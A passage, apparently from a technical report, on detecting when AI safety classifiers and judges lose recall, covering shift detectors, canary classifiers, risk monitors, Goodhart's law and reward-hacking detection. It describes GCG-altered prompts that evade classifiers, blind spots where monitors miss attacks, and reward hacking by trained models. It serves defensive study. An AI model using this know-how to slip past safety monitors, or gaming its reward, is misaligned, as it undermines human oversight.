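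Yang and colleagues built a two-stage check for rephrased test questions. An embedding search first finds the training texts most similar to each question, and a strong language model such as GPT-4 then decides whether any of them is the same question in different words. In two public collections of training data, the check found overlaps with 8–18% of HumanEval. Like the cascades that protect deployed models, it can't recover a match that its first stage misses, and its results depend on another language-model judge.

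Researchers have since raised the same doubt about tests of safety judges. Eiras and colleagues noted that three of the four judges they tested were released after the test dataset, and that some developers may have trained on it or on very similar data. Young raised the same possibility for guard models, whose recall was often lower on newly written prompts. Yang and colleagues recommended new, single-use tests, which avoid the problem but make results harder to compare over time.

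If contamination has taught a model to refuse AdvBench's prompts, the model will have a low attack success rate there even if it answers similar requests elsewhere. This could explain part of the increase in attack success rate that Golchin and Wetter found, because rewriting removes familiar sentences along with alarming words. Rewording each prompt while keeping its alarming vocabulary and real-world setting could separate the two explanations. If the success rate stayed near 4%, memorised sentences would explain little of the increase. If it rose sharply, the models had probably learned to recognise the benchmark.

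## Alarms that need no labels

Fresh human labels can show that a judge or a classifier has lost recall, and a shift detector could help an operator decide when to pay for them. The detector compares recent inputs or scores with a reference sample and raises an alarm when they differ by more than chance would explain. It needs no labels while it runs, so the operator can apply it to all traffic.

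### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov detector

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) detector uses only the classifier's scores. Leong tested a version that works as follows:

1. Collect scores from traffic known to be normal and freeze them as the reference.
2. Keep a sliding window of the most recent scores, for example the last 100. Each new score replaces the oldest.
3. For every possible score s, calculate the share of reference scores at or below s, and the same share for the window. These shares form the two cumulative distributions.
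4. Find the largest gap between the two distributions.
5. Raise an alarm if the gap exceeds a threshold.

In symbols, the gap is

D = max over s of |F_window(s) − F_reference(s)|

Suppose 90% of the reference scores are at or below 0.1, but only 60% of the scores in the window are. The gap at 0.1 is 0.30, and D is 0.30 if no other score has a larger gap.

For a single window of 100 scores and a very large reference, the standard threshold at the 5% level is 1.36 / √100, or about 0.136. A detector in continuous use needs a higher threshold, because every new request creates a new window and another chance of a false alarm. Leong therefore ran the detector on 50 streams of harmless prompts, recorded the largest gap in each stream and set the threshold at the 97th percentile of those gaps.

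For DeBERTa, a small text classifier, this gave a threshold of 0.187 with 500 reference scores and 0.292 with 100. When shifted prompts gradually rose to 30% of the traffic, the detector with 500 reference scores raised an alarm in all ten test streams, and the detector with 100 did so in four.

### Why 250 extra misses go unnoticed

In the example of 1,000,000 requests, a fall in recall from 95% to 70% moves 250 harmful requests from above the classifier's threshold to below it. If all other scores stay the same, the share of scores at or below any given value changes by at most

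250 / 1,000,000 = 0.00025

A window of 100 needs a gap of about 0.136, more than 500 times as large. Only about one window in ten would contain a harmful request.

A longer window helps very little. The standard threshold falls to 0.00025 only when the window contains about 30 million requests, and the reference would have to be even larger. With a window that large, any harmless change that affected one request in 4,000 could also trigger the alarm.

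Other detectors add up small deviations over time. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, keeps a running total:

S_new = max(0, S_old + z − k)

Here z is the number of standard deviations by which the latest score exceeds the normal average, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. In Leong's simulation, CUSUM took about 930 requests to detect a shift in 4% of the scores. The KS detector needed 20% of the scores to be shifted to detect the change in at least 80% of streams. But 4% is 40 times the share of harmful requests in the example, and the simulation shifted scores upward, whereas losing 250 detections would lower the average score. The drop would be at most 0.00025, or about 0.003 of the standard deviation Leong measured for DeBERTa on harmless prompts.

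If harmful text gets the same scores as harmless text, no test that uses only the scores can detect it, however common it becomes. Leong tested something close to this case, using 22 harmful prompts that an automated attack, GCG, had altered until DeBERTa scored them as safe. The KS detector caught the shift in DeBERTa's scores in only 2 of 40 runs. Llama Guard 3 still gave most of the same prompts high scores, and the detector caught the shift in its scores in 14 of 40 runs. A shift of only 22 prompts is near the limit of what the detector can pick up even when the classifier recognises the harm, so the difference between the classifiers is more informative than either rate alone.

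### What Leong's main experiment detected

Leong's main experiment gave much better results, but under conditions that favoured detection. It tested the KS detector on four classifiers: DeBERTa, a moderation model called Text-Moderation, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 prompts with one of five shifts:

- GPT-4o reworded harmful prompts.
- Harmful prompts mixed languages, in this case as Singlish, a variety of English spoken in Singapore.
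- Harmful passages appeared inside long harmless texts.
- Real jailbreaks came from public collections.
- GCG added a string of characters to harmful prompts.

With 20 random seeds and windows of 100 and 200, this made 800 runs. Leong counted a run as a success only if the alarm came after the shift began and a paired stream of harmless prompts produced no alarm. By this measure, called control-validated detection, the detector succeeded in 694 runs, or 86.8%. With a window of 100, the alarm came an average of 39.7 prompts after the shift began.

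The detector eventually raised an alarm on all 800 shifted streams. The 106 failures were runs in which it raised an alarm before the shift, on the paired harmless stream, or both. False alarm rates on the harmless streams ranged from 2.0% for Text-Moderation to 9.5% for DeBERTa, but Leong had used some of the same prompts to set the thresholds, so these rates may be too low.

The table shows the average delay in prompts, over both window sizes.

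| Shift | DeBERTa | Text-Moderation | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | 28.4 | 34.6 | 69.6 | 85.6 |
| Mixed languages | 32.2 | 33.2 | 93.9 | 83.3 |
| Long texts | 24.5 | 29.6 | 47.2 | 43.9 |
| Real jailbreaks | 23.5 | 24.8 | 42.4 | 27.6 |
| GCG | 36.5 | 25.3 | 27.9 | 27.7 |

The detector was slowest to react to rewording and mixed languages with the two larger guards, and to GCG with DeBERTa. Leong concludes that operators should tune monitoring to each classifier.

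These results do not measure how well the detector notices a loss of accuracy. The reference prompts were all harmless and most of the shifted prompts were harmful, so the share of harmful prompts jumped from zero to nearly 100%. A classifier with perfect recall would give the new prompts high scores and trigger the alarm quickly, while one that missed most of them would trigger it slowly or not at all. A fast alarm may therefore mean that the classifier is working. In the example, where one request in a thousand is harmful, 40 harmful requests would be spread over about 40,000 requests instead of arriving one after another.

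GPT-4o refused to reword an estimated 14–20% of the prompts in the first group of shifted prompts, so the detector received refusals instead. The software also cut every prompt to 1,000 characters, which left only harmless text in two thirds of the long examples. So the delays for long texts mostly reflect how fast the detector reacts to that harmless text.

### Harmless shift and harmful shift

Harmless changes in traffic can cause many more false alarms. Leong set the KS threshold on prompts from one dataset, then ran the detector on harmless prompts from five sources, including code, creative writing and longer conversations. The false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, mainly because of creative writing. Leong had removed all prompts that DeBERTa scored above 0.5, including 62% of the creative ones, so unfiltered traffic might have produced more false alarms.

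Setting a new threshold on the mixed traffic reduced the rate to 2.6%. An operator can do this for existing kinds of traffic, but not for a use of the product that nobody has thought of yet. CUSUM's behaviour on mixed traffic is unclear because it raised false alarms in all streams in one experiment and in 6.6% of streams in another, and Leong did not reconcile the two results.

A change in the inputs and a loss of recall can occur separately or together:

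| | Recall stays the same | Recall falls |
|---|---|---|
| **Inputs change noticeably** | More people ask for fiction, and the classifier catches the same share of harmful requests as before. | People start to upload long code files, and a probe trained on short prompts misses attacks inside them. |
| **Inputs hardly change** | Topics and attacks stay much the same. | A few hundred harmful requests in a million use new wording, or a new policy prohibits something people already asked for. |

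A shift detector helps with the long code files, but it raises a false alarm about the fiction and misses both cases in the bottom right cell. The operator would at least know about the change of policy.

An alarm's value depends on how often each case occurs. Suppose that in a year a service has 12 visible shifts, of which ten are harmless and two reduce recall, and also loses recall twice with no visible shift. A detector that caught every visible shift would raise 12 alarms, two of them justified, and the operator would still miss half of the losses.

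### A second classifier as a canary

A canary classifier scores the same inputs as the main classifier, and a large difference between their scores raises an alarm. This can reveal harmful text that the main classifier confidently scored as safe, which a test on that classifier's scores alone cannot do.

Leong used GCG to alter 100 harmful prompts to try to make DeBERTa score them as safe. Afterwards, 49 scored below DeBERTa's threshold, including two that were below it before the changes. Leong then compared DeBERTa's scores with those of other classifiers and set each alarm threshold so that 5% of clean inputs would exceed it.

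| Canary | Evasive inputs flagged |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 37 of 49 (75.5%) |
| Text-Moderation | 46 of 49 (93.9%) |
| Either of the two | 48 of 49 (98.0%) |

When Leong added random text of the same length instead, the Llama Guard pairing flagged only 6 of 49, so the canary was responding to more than strange text. Text-Moderation has the same architecture as DeBERTa, so a canary can detect this attack without being a very different kind of model.

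A false alarm rate of 5% is high for a busy service. In the example, the main classifier misses 300 harmful requests once its recall falls to 70%. If the Llama Guard canary caught 75.5% of them, it would find about 227 and raise about 49,000 false alarms. Reviewers would find one missed harmful request for every 220 alarms, which is still much better than the one in about 3,300 they would find by randomly auditing unflagged requests.

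A general-purpose language model can also serve as a canary. GPT-4o mini caught 41 of the 49 evasive inputs under a different rule, which raised an alarm only when the canary scored an input at 0.5 or more and DeBERTa scored it below 0.5. It wrongly flagged 7 of 1,000 harmless prompts. At these rates, about one alarm in 29 would be a real miss by DeBERTa. GPT-4o mini's detection rate fell from 84% to 63% when the prompts were in Spanish.

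Disagreement can't reveal a mistake that both models make. If the canary's recall is 70% and its errors are independent of the main classifier's, it will catch 210 of the 300 missed requests. If it has learned similar shortcuts, it might catch only 60 of them and still have 70% recall over all harmful requests, because it does well on the requests the main classifier already catches. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found such shared errors among judges.

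GCG is a favourable test for a canary because it searches for text that fools one particular model. An indirectly worded request could fool the main classifier and the canary in the same way. The canary also helps less against an attacker who adapts to both models.

Low disagreement can mean that both models are recognising the harm. In another of Leong's tests, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 disagreed enough to raise an alarm on only 1 of 50 harmful prompts. Their average scores were 0.81 and 0.78, so both had usually recognised the harm and the canary could add little.

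### Tests on embeddings

Embeddings can change even when scores do not. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the embeddings in a window with those in a reference sample:

MMD² = average similarity within the window + average similarity within the reference − 2 × average similarity between them

The similarity of two embeddings x and y is exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²), which is 1 if they are identical and falls toward 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the constant σ. If the window and the reference come from the same distribution, MMD² should be close to zero. If the window contains a new kind of text, its items are usually more similar to each other than to the reference, and MMD² rises.

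Leong tested MMD on 120 streams, covering all four classifiers and three types of shift. MMD detected every shift as soon as it had a full window of 100 shifted prompts. False alarm rates ranged from 0% to 10%, based on only 30 harmless windows per classifier. Because every test window contained only shifted prompts, the experiment doesn't show how MMD would perform when one prompt in a thousand is harmful.

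Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) rises when inputs shift to a new topic or language, whether or not recall has changed. The operator must also collect a new reference sample after the embedding model is updated.

### Why the conformal repair collapsed

An alarm would be more useful if the system could then adjust itself without new labels. Leong tried this with conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible labels instead of a single one. The set might contain "harmful", "harmless", both or neither, and the system makes a decision only if the set contains exactly one label. Leong aimed for 90% coverage, meaning that 90% of the sets contain the true label. The method guarantees this if the new inputs come from the same distribution as a labelled calibration set.

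This guarantee no longer applies after a shift. On reworded harmful prompts, coverage fell from 91% to 39.5% for DeBERTa and from 89% to 17.5% for Llama Guard. The proposed fix is importance weighting, which gives more weight to calibration examples of the kinds of text that have become more common.

Leong estimated the weights with a logistic regression trained to distinguish old embeddings from new ones, and limited them to between 0.1 and 10. The repair failed for Text-Moderation, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma on all three types of shift tested.

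The repair did almost nothing because the regression had only a few hundred examples, while each embedding contained between 768 and 4,096 numbers. With so many numbers per example, the regression could separate the old examples from the new ones perfectly. It then gave every calibration example a near-zero chance of being new, so every weight fell to the minimum of 0.1. Because the weights were all equal, they left the relative importance of the examples unchanged.

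A common check on such weights also looked healthy. The effective sample size estimates how many equally weighted examples would carry the same information. For 300 calibration examples, it was

(Σw)² / Σw² = (300 × 0.1)² / (300 × 0.1²) = 300

This is the highest possible value, and normally a good sign.

To check the explanation, Leong randomly split ordinary harmless prompts into an "old" and a "new" group. With Text-Moderation's embeddings, the regression separated 94% of its training examples but did no better than chance on other examples, because it had memorised meaningless differences between the groups.

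Compressing the embeddings to 32 numbers made this kind of memorisation harder. On real jailbreaks, coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. Both collapsed again at 128 numbers. DeBERTa never collapsed completely. Its coverage on reworded prompts rose from 39.5% to 78.5% without compression, but on GCG prompts it rose by only two percentage points.

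Higher coverage doesn't necessarily mean better decisions, because a set that contains both labels always includes the right one but doesn't choose between them. Leong did not measure how often the sets contained both labels. Also, all the calibration examples were harmless and all the new ones were harmful, so no choice of weights could show how the classifier scores harmful text.

### Sequential tests and repeated looks

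A weekly test with a 5% false alarm rate has a 93% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a year, if the tests are independent. Sequential tests limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long monitoring lasts.

Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, describe such a test as a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. Each new observation gets a p-value, the share of scores at least as unusual as its own. If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money, and each bet multiplies the total by

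1 + ε(p − 0.5)

Here ε can be −1, 0 or 1. With ε = −1, a p-value of 0.05 multiplies the money by 1.45 and a p-value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. The average multiplier is 1 if nothing has changed, so the gambler can't expect to profit. Nine p-values of 0.05 in a row would turn 1 unit into 28. The chance of ever reaching an alarm threshold of c units by luck is at most 1/c, so a threshold of 20 limits that chance to 5%.

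The *WATCH* system runs two of these tests. The main one measures how unusual an input and its true label are together, for example by the difference between the prediction and the outcome, so it needs labels throughout. A companion test uses only the inputs. Prinster and colleagues illustrate the combination with a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from a patient's age:

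| Change | Companion test | Main test |
|---|---|---|
| More young adults, whom the model already predicts well | Detects a shift and starts an adjustment | No alarm |
| Much older patients than in the training data | Detects a shift | Alarm, because adjustment can't compensate |
| A new infection that is severe in children | Detects nothing | Alarm, because the same inputs now have different outcomes |

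The main test can therefore separate harmless shifts from harmful ones, which an input test can't do. Its adjustment relies on weights like those in the conformal repair, so it could collapse in the same way if an operator estimated them from large embeddings. For a safety classifier, it would also need human labels for a steady sample of traffic, including requests the classifier did not flag.

Betting tests can also run on unlabeled scores. Leong compared one with the KS detector, giving both the same 500 reference scores. The KS detector was faster, with an average delay of 27.5 prompts compared with 35.7 for the betting test. The betting test's advantage is its limit on false alarms, but that limit holds only if the test uses the true average of normal scores. When Leong estimated the average from 500 scores, false alarm rates in simulations rose from 0.0–0.8% to 1.0–4.5%.

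A false alarm here means an alarm when nothing has changed. If harmless traffic changes, a betting test on scores may well raise an alarm, and that doesn't count as a false alarm under the guarantee.

### Monitoring errors instead of inputs

Risk monitors track how often a model is wrong, so they ignore changes that do no damage. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, developed them for models that keep adjusting themselves to unlabelled data. Their labelled version raises an alarm when

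lower limit for the average loss since deployment > upper limit for the original loss + tolerance

The loss can be 1 for an error and 0 for a correct prediction. The limits allow for chance and for repeated checks of the data. Because the monitor uses the average since deployment, a long period of good results can delay the alarm. If the error rate is 5% for 90 days and 15% for the next 10, the average over all 100 days is only 6%.

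Overall accuracy barely changes when recall on rare harmful requests falls, so an operator would have to calculate the loss on harmful requests alone.

Without new labels, Schirmer and colleagues use the model's uncertainty as a stand-in for its loss. For a loss of 0 or 1, their lower limit on the error rate is essentially

share of new inputs with high uncertainty − share of old inputs with high uncertainty but a correct prediction

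The second term comes from labelled data collected before deployment. If the model is uncertain about 18% of the new inputs, and was uncertain but correct on 6% of the old ones, the estimated error rate on the new inputs is at least 12%.

This calculation assumes that any increase in correct predictions with high uncertainty is no larger than the increase in errors with low uncertainty. These confident errors therefore can't break the guarantee against false alarms, but they don't help trigger an alarm either.

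*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024), from JPMorgan's AI research group, replaces the true errors with estimates from another model. A calibrated threshold controls false alarms even when these estimates are imperfect. The method performed well on several kinds of shift in real datasets, but on a new kind of attack, the error estimator may be as unreliable as the classifier it monitors.

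The table compares the labels that each alarm needs, apart from those used to train the classifiers.

| Alarm | Labels during setup | Labels during use | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS or betting test on scores | No | No | A change in scores |
| MMD | No | No | A change in embeddings |
| Canary classifier | No | No | Disagreement between classifiers |
| Betting test on inputs and outcomes | Yes | Yes | Outcomes that no longer fit the predictions |
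| Risk monitor, labelled | Yes | Yes | A higher average loss |
| Risk monitor, unlabelled | Yes | No | More uncertainty or more estimated errors |

A guarantee about false alarms says little about recall. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested alarms that stop an individual conversation when a guard's safety score falls too low. They choose the most sensitive threshold that satisfies

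n/(n + 1) × false alarm rate + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε

Here n is the number of safe conversations in a labelled calibration set and ε is the highest acceptable false alarm rate. With 99 safe conversations and a limit of 5%, the threshold can wrongly flag at most four of them.

False alarms stayed within the chosen limits on both safety datasets. But the monitor caught less than 80% of the unsafe conversations in a collection of attacks on an Anthropic model, where it used Llama Guard's scores. It caught nearly all the unsafe examples in the other dataset, where it used a guard trained on similar data. The guarantee assumes that new conversations come from the same distribution as the calibration set, so it may fail if that distribution shifts.

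### The blind spots of seven signals

Fraud teams face a related problem because a bank may not learn that a payment was fraudulent until weeks later. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) lists seven signals that can be used in the meantime and describes what each one misses. The examples in the second column apply these signals to safety classifiers.

| Signal | Example for a safety classifier | Main blind spot |
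|---|---|---|
| Scores | KS detector | Attacks that leave the scores unchanged |
| Inputs | Tests on topics or embeddings | New correct labels for the same inputs |
| Uncertainty | Unlabelled risk monitor | Confident errors |
| Disagreement between models | Canary classifier | Errors that the models share |
| Daily operations | User complaints, decisions that reviewers reverse | Delays of days or weeks, and changes with other causes |
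| Early outcomes | The first cases an investigation confirms | Early cases that are unlike later ones |
| Substitute labels | Verdicts from rules or another model | Errors in the substitutes, which attackers may exploit |

Solozobov tested the first three signals on 590,540 online transactions, 3.5% of them fraudulent. A combined score detected artificial changes to the inputs in all five test periods, whether or not the labels also changed. It did not detect changes to the labels alone in any period.

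The perfect detection rate depends on a comparison that a real operator can't make. Solozobov counted a detection when the combined score differed by more than 0.05 from its value for the same period without the artificial change. Even without any artificial change, the score fell from 0.751 to 0.294 over the five periods, partly because the available labels were getting older. In the first period, changing only the inputs lowered the score by 0.098, which would be hard to recognise against that decline.

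That first detection was also an example of harmless shift. The model's F1 was 0.179 with the altered inputs and 0.178 without them.

Solozobov simulated changed labels by relabelling a growing share of the fraudulent transactions as legitimate, and F1 fell to 0.008. The three signals could not have detected the change, because the inputs and scores they used stayed exactly the same. If the relabelled transactions were chosen at random, the model's recall on the remaining fraud would have stayed about the same, and F1 would have fallen mainly because fraud had become rarer. The experiment shows that the signals can miss a change in labels, but it doesn't measure how much recall an operator could lose without noticing.

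Solozobov proposes checking true outcomes regularly, at intervals shorter than the longest gap in evidence the organisation can accept. Banks eventually learn many of these outcomes when customers report fraud, but the operator of a safety classifier usually has to find them by reviewing requests that raised no alarm.

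## Whether lost recall warns that a proxy has left its target

Shift detectors respond only after the traffic changes. In a paraphrase test, researchers reword inputs themselves, so they may find a proxy's weakness before real inputs expose it. If that works, lost recall on reworded inputs could give early warning that a safety classifier or judge will soon stop tracking its target.

### The argument for a warning

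A proxy can agree with its target because it relies on features that share a cause with the target, or because it relies on shortcut features, such as a familiar jailbreak phrase. Exact quantities are an example of the first kind. An answer contains them because it gives real help, so a judge that responds to them will usually keep working when the wording changes.

The argument then runs as follows:

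1. Rewording changes the shortcut features and leaves the target as it was.
2. A proxy that relied on those features changes its verdicts, and its recall falls.
3. The size of the loss shows how much the proxy relied on them.
4. Attackers, or a training process that rewards high proxy scores, will exploit the same features later, so the loss in the test comes before the damage.

A simple model shows how much such a test can reveal. Write the proxy's score as

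M = G + W + R

Here G is the target, W is the error that depends on wording, and R is the error that stays the same across wordings. Rewording an item draws a new W and leaves G and R unchanged, so the variation within a paraphrase set measures only W. Suppose the three parts are uncorrelated, W has a variance of 0.4 and R has a variance of 0.1. A paraphrase test then picks up four fifths of the error variance. If the variances were swapped, it would pick up one fifth, although the proxy would be just as inaccurate. An operator can't tell from the test which case applies.

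A bigger difficulty is that the test can reveal a weakness but not when it will start to matter. If the paraphrase set is fixed and nobody has retrained the classifier, the test gives the same result in December as in January. For the test to warn at a particular time, something in it has to change.

For instance, an operator could reword the harmful requests that the classifier caught each month and measure what share then pass. If that share rose from 5% in January to 12% in June, harmful traffic would probably be moving towards the edge of what the classifier recognises. The sample would not include attacks that the classifier missed in the first place. Repeated tests suit judges better when a model is in training, because its answers keep changing and researchers can reword the new ones.

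### Four ways a measure can fail

The last step of the argument is a form of Goodhart's law, the principle that measures become less reliable when they are optimised for, named after a remark by the economist Charles Goodhart about monetary policy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms. The examples below apply them to safety classifiers and judges.

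| Variant | What goes wrong | Example | What a paraphrase test could reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing the best proxy score also selects lucky errors. | A developer keeps the model version with the lowest attack success rate, which is partly due to the judge's mistakes. | The errors that depend on wording |
| Extremal | The usual relation breaks down at extreme values. | Long training produces answers unlike any on which researchers validated the judge. | The failure, if researchers reword those unusual answers |
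| Causal | Changing the proxy does not change the target. | A model learns to open with an apology, which lowers the judge's harm score but not the harm. | The reliance on that feature, if the rewording changes it |
| Adversarial | Someone with different aims exploits the proxy. | An attacker looks for wording that the classifier misses. | The weakness, but not whether anyone is using it |

The rewording test fits the causal variant best, because rewording is an intervention that changes one influence on the score while the target stays fixed. For the extremal variant, the test could easily come too early, since a judge may handle every rewording of today's answers and still fail on the answers that another month of training produces.

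### When a weaker correlation does no harm

A proxy can become less informative without leading anyone astray. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, express this in mathematical terms. They write the proxy as M = G + ξ, where ξ is the discrepancy between proxy and goal. They represent optimisation by keeping only cases in which M exceeds a threshold m, then raising m. Four outcomes are possible:

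| Outcome | What happens as m rises |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart | The proxy stays correlated with the goal, and the expected goal approaches its maximum. |
| Benign | The correlation falls to zero, but the expected goal still approaches its maximum. |
| Weak | The expected goal stays below some level short of its maximum. |
| Strong | The expected goal falls to its minimum. |

The benign outcome occurs when the goal and the discrepancy both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the discrepancy. For example, if the proxy and the goal have a correlation of 0.80 over all cases, their correlation is only about 0.33 among the 0.1% of cases with the highest proxy scores. Yet the average goal value in that group is 2.7 standard deviations above the general average, so selecting by the proxy still works very well, and an alarm triggered by the drop in correlation would be a false alarm.

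For the strong outcome, Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which the discrepancy is heavy-tailed, meaning that very large values are rare but not negligible, and tends to be large when the goal is small. For large m,

expected goal ≈ (η/m)^(b − 1)

where η and b set the scale and shape of the discrepancy. With η = 1 and b = 3, a threshold of 20 leaves an expected goal of about 0.0025, compared with 1 when there is no selection. High proxy scores then come almost entirely from the discrepancy.

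Lost recall could serve as a warning only if it distinguished these outcomes, which differ mainly in the most extreme cases. A paraphrase test on a few hundred ordinary items contains hardly any such cases. The results also apply more directly to the unbounded scores developers use in training than to a classifier's score, which lies between 0 and 1 and so has no heavy tail.

### Where the argument can fail

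A proxy that survives rewording may still fail on some other change. In tests by Eiras and colleagues, WildGuard performed fairly well on answers retold as stories but missed every harmful answer when the answers were deliberately altered in one particular way. Benchmarks have a similar limitation. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues found that language models trained by reinforcement learning on a benchmark's training questions did nearly as well as models trained on its test questions. But the methods performed poorly when the distribution or difficulty of the questions changed.

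The best reply is that a large loss of recall can be good evidence of a fault even if a small loss is poor evidence of soundness. That seems right, but developers still couldn't treat a good paraphrase result as enough to clear a classifier for use, and the test could only catch failures that involve wording.

Shared blind spots are harder to deal with. Models usually write the rewordings and check that the meaning is the same, and the classifier may itself be a language model that learned from similar text. Pinneri and Louizos used one model for both writing and checking. Suppose the classifier misses 80% of a certain kind of rewording, which makes up 10% of the rewordings people use but only 1% of those the paraphrasing model writes. The classifier would lose about eight points of recall in use but less than one point in the test. Researchers can reduce this error by collecting rewordings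 from people and unrelated models, and by having reviewers check the changed verdicts, but the test will still leave out wordings that nobody thought of.

The target may also have changed. A paraphrase test holds the correct label fixed, so it can't detect a new policy that changes the label. It also can't detect that the human labels are a poor measure of real harm, since a judge can agree with its raters on every rewording while both mistake confident nonsense for dangerous help. A defender of the test could reply that it was only meant to detect reliance on wording, and that a changed target calls for new labels whatever the test finds. In practice this means dating each test set, recording the policy behind its labels and relabelling a sample when the policy changes.

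Finally, training a guard to close the paraphrase gap may remove the warning without making the guard more accurate. In the model above, consistency training reduces W. If the guard averages its scores over many wordings, some of the error cancels out and the guard improves. But it may instead learn to repeat the error from one wording on all the others. W then falls to zero and R rises from 0.1 to 0.5, so the guard is as inaccurate as before, but the error can no longer be detected by rephrasing the input.

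Developers could respond by reserving some styles of rewording for testing and measuring recall against human labels before and after training, though even a reserved test may not stay independent. *Held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained*, a post on research at Aether Research, found in preliminary experiments with one model and one coding environment that training against one monitor could weaken others not used in the training. Developers would therefore need to check the reserved test against labels as well.

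### How a reward model leaves its target

The best-known measurements of a proxy leaving its target come from reward models, which developers train to predict human preferences and then use to train language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters, who would have cost too much. They trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's ratings, then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded its scores from both the proxy and the gold model.

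The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, reached a peak and fell. Two formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Best-of-n generates n answers and keeps the one the proxy rates highest. The distance d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the optimised model's answers have moved from the original model's. The constants α and β depend on the proxy.

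If α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the gold score under best-of-n peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. With β = 0.5, it would peak at d = 1, or the best of about six.

If sensitivity to rewording measures how much a proxy relies on exploitable features, the gold score should peak sooner when optimizing against a more sensitive proxy. Gao and colleagues did not measure that sensitivity, so their curves don't test the early-warning argument. Someone could use their design to test it by training 30 reward models, measuring how much each one's scores change when answers are reworded, and checking whether the gold score peaks at a shorter distance for the more sensitive models.

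A smooth rise and fall would give developers time to notice the problem, but later theory makes this less certain. Majka and El-Mhamdi cite a 2024 result that, for heavy-tailed rewards, some model always has an arbitrarily high proxy reward and a low true reward while staying close to the original by the same divergence. The result doesn't show that training would find such a model, but it means a small d doesn't guarantee that the proxy can be trusted.

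### Evaluator stress tests

An evaluator stress test alters an answer in a controlled way and checks whether the evaluator's score responds as it should. In a paraphrase test, for example, the score should stay the same. *RubricRobustness* tests automatic graders that check answers against a list of expert criteria. It takes answers the grader has already scored and damages them by reversing the meaning of statements, removing parts or adding irrelevant text, which should change the score.

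Both kinds of test are necessary. A guard that flags nothing never changes its verdict when an input is reworded, so it would pass a paraphrase test perfectly. Only a test that changes the input's meaning, so that the correct verdict changes too, can reveal the failure.

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, measured how well automatic detectors find reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward without doing what its designers intended. They ran six detectors on 15,247 episodes from 15 environments, including Atari games and simulated robots. On the 2,156 episodes that experts labelled, the detectors had a precision of 78.4% and a recall of 81.7%. The researchers revised the paper in January 2026 as *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*.

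The 2025 detectors do not test paraphrases, and some need information that a safety team would lack. One compares the proxy reward with the true reward over a sliding window of 50 time steps and raises an alarm when their correlation falls more than 0.5 below the expected level. Game environments can supply a true reward throughout an episode. The equivalent for a safety classifier would be a steady supply of human labels, and the operator could calculate recall directly from those.

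The precision also doesn't determine the false alarm rate, which depends on the share of labelled episodes that involved hacking. With a precision of 78.4% and a recall of 81.7%, false alarms would occur on 5.6% of normal episodes if that share was 20%, and on 22.5% if it was 50%. Shihab and colleagues chose their thresholds by cross-validation on the same labelled episodes, so performance could be somewhat worse on other episodes.

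They define detection latency as the time from the start of hacking to its detection, so even zero latency would mean an immediate alarm rather than an advance warning.

### A proxy that looks sound overall

Companies have a related problem when they test changes to a website or an app. The outcome they care about, such as whether users stay, may take months to observe, so they decide on the basis of early clicks or visits. Amudala (2026), in *PROXIMA*, rates such proxies with a score that combines three measures:

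reliability = 0.6C + 0.2A + 0.2(1 − F)

C is the correlation between the effects on the proxy and on the long-term outcome, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A is the share of experiments in which both effects are in the same direction. F, the fragility rate, is the share of user segments in which the effect on the proxy is in the opposite direction to the overall long-term effect.

Amudala simulated 80 experiments from two public datasets. The table shows the results for the best proxy.

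| | Advertising | Video recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 50 | 30 |
| C | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| A | 100% | 97% |
| F | 13% | 68% |
| Reliability | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Same decision as the long-term outcome | 100% | 96.7% |

On the video data, the proxy pointed the wrong way in two thirds of the segments but still led to the right decision almost every time. The decision rates are less impressive than they look, because the long-term outcome favoured launching in all 50 advertising experiments and in 29 of the 30 video ones. A company that launched every change without looking at any data would have done just as well as the proxy.

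The fragility rate is also flawed because it compares each segment with the overall outcome instead of the segment's own. If a change drives away one group of users and a proxy correctly detects this, the segment still counts as fragile. Choosing the proxy by plain correlation led to the same choices and decisions.

Amudala suggests that high fragility could serve as an early warning of Goodhart-style failure. The simulated experiments don't follow a proxy as it fails, so they don't show how early the warning would come. The idea is still useful for safety classifiers. Suppose indirect wording makes up 10% of harmful requests, and recall on it falls from 86% to 40% while recall on everything else stays at 96%. Overall recall falls only from 95% to 90.4%. Measuring recall separately for each kind of wording would make the loss obvious, provided each kind has enough labelled examples.

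### Held-out tests under selection pressure

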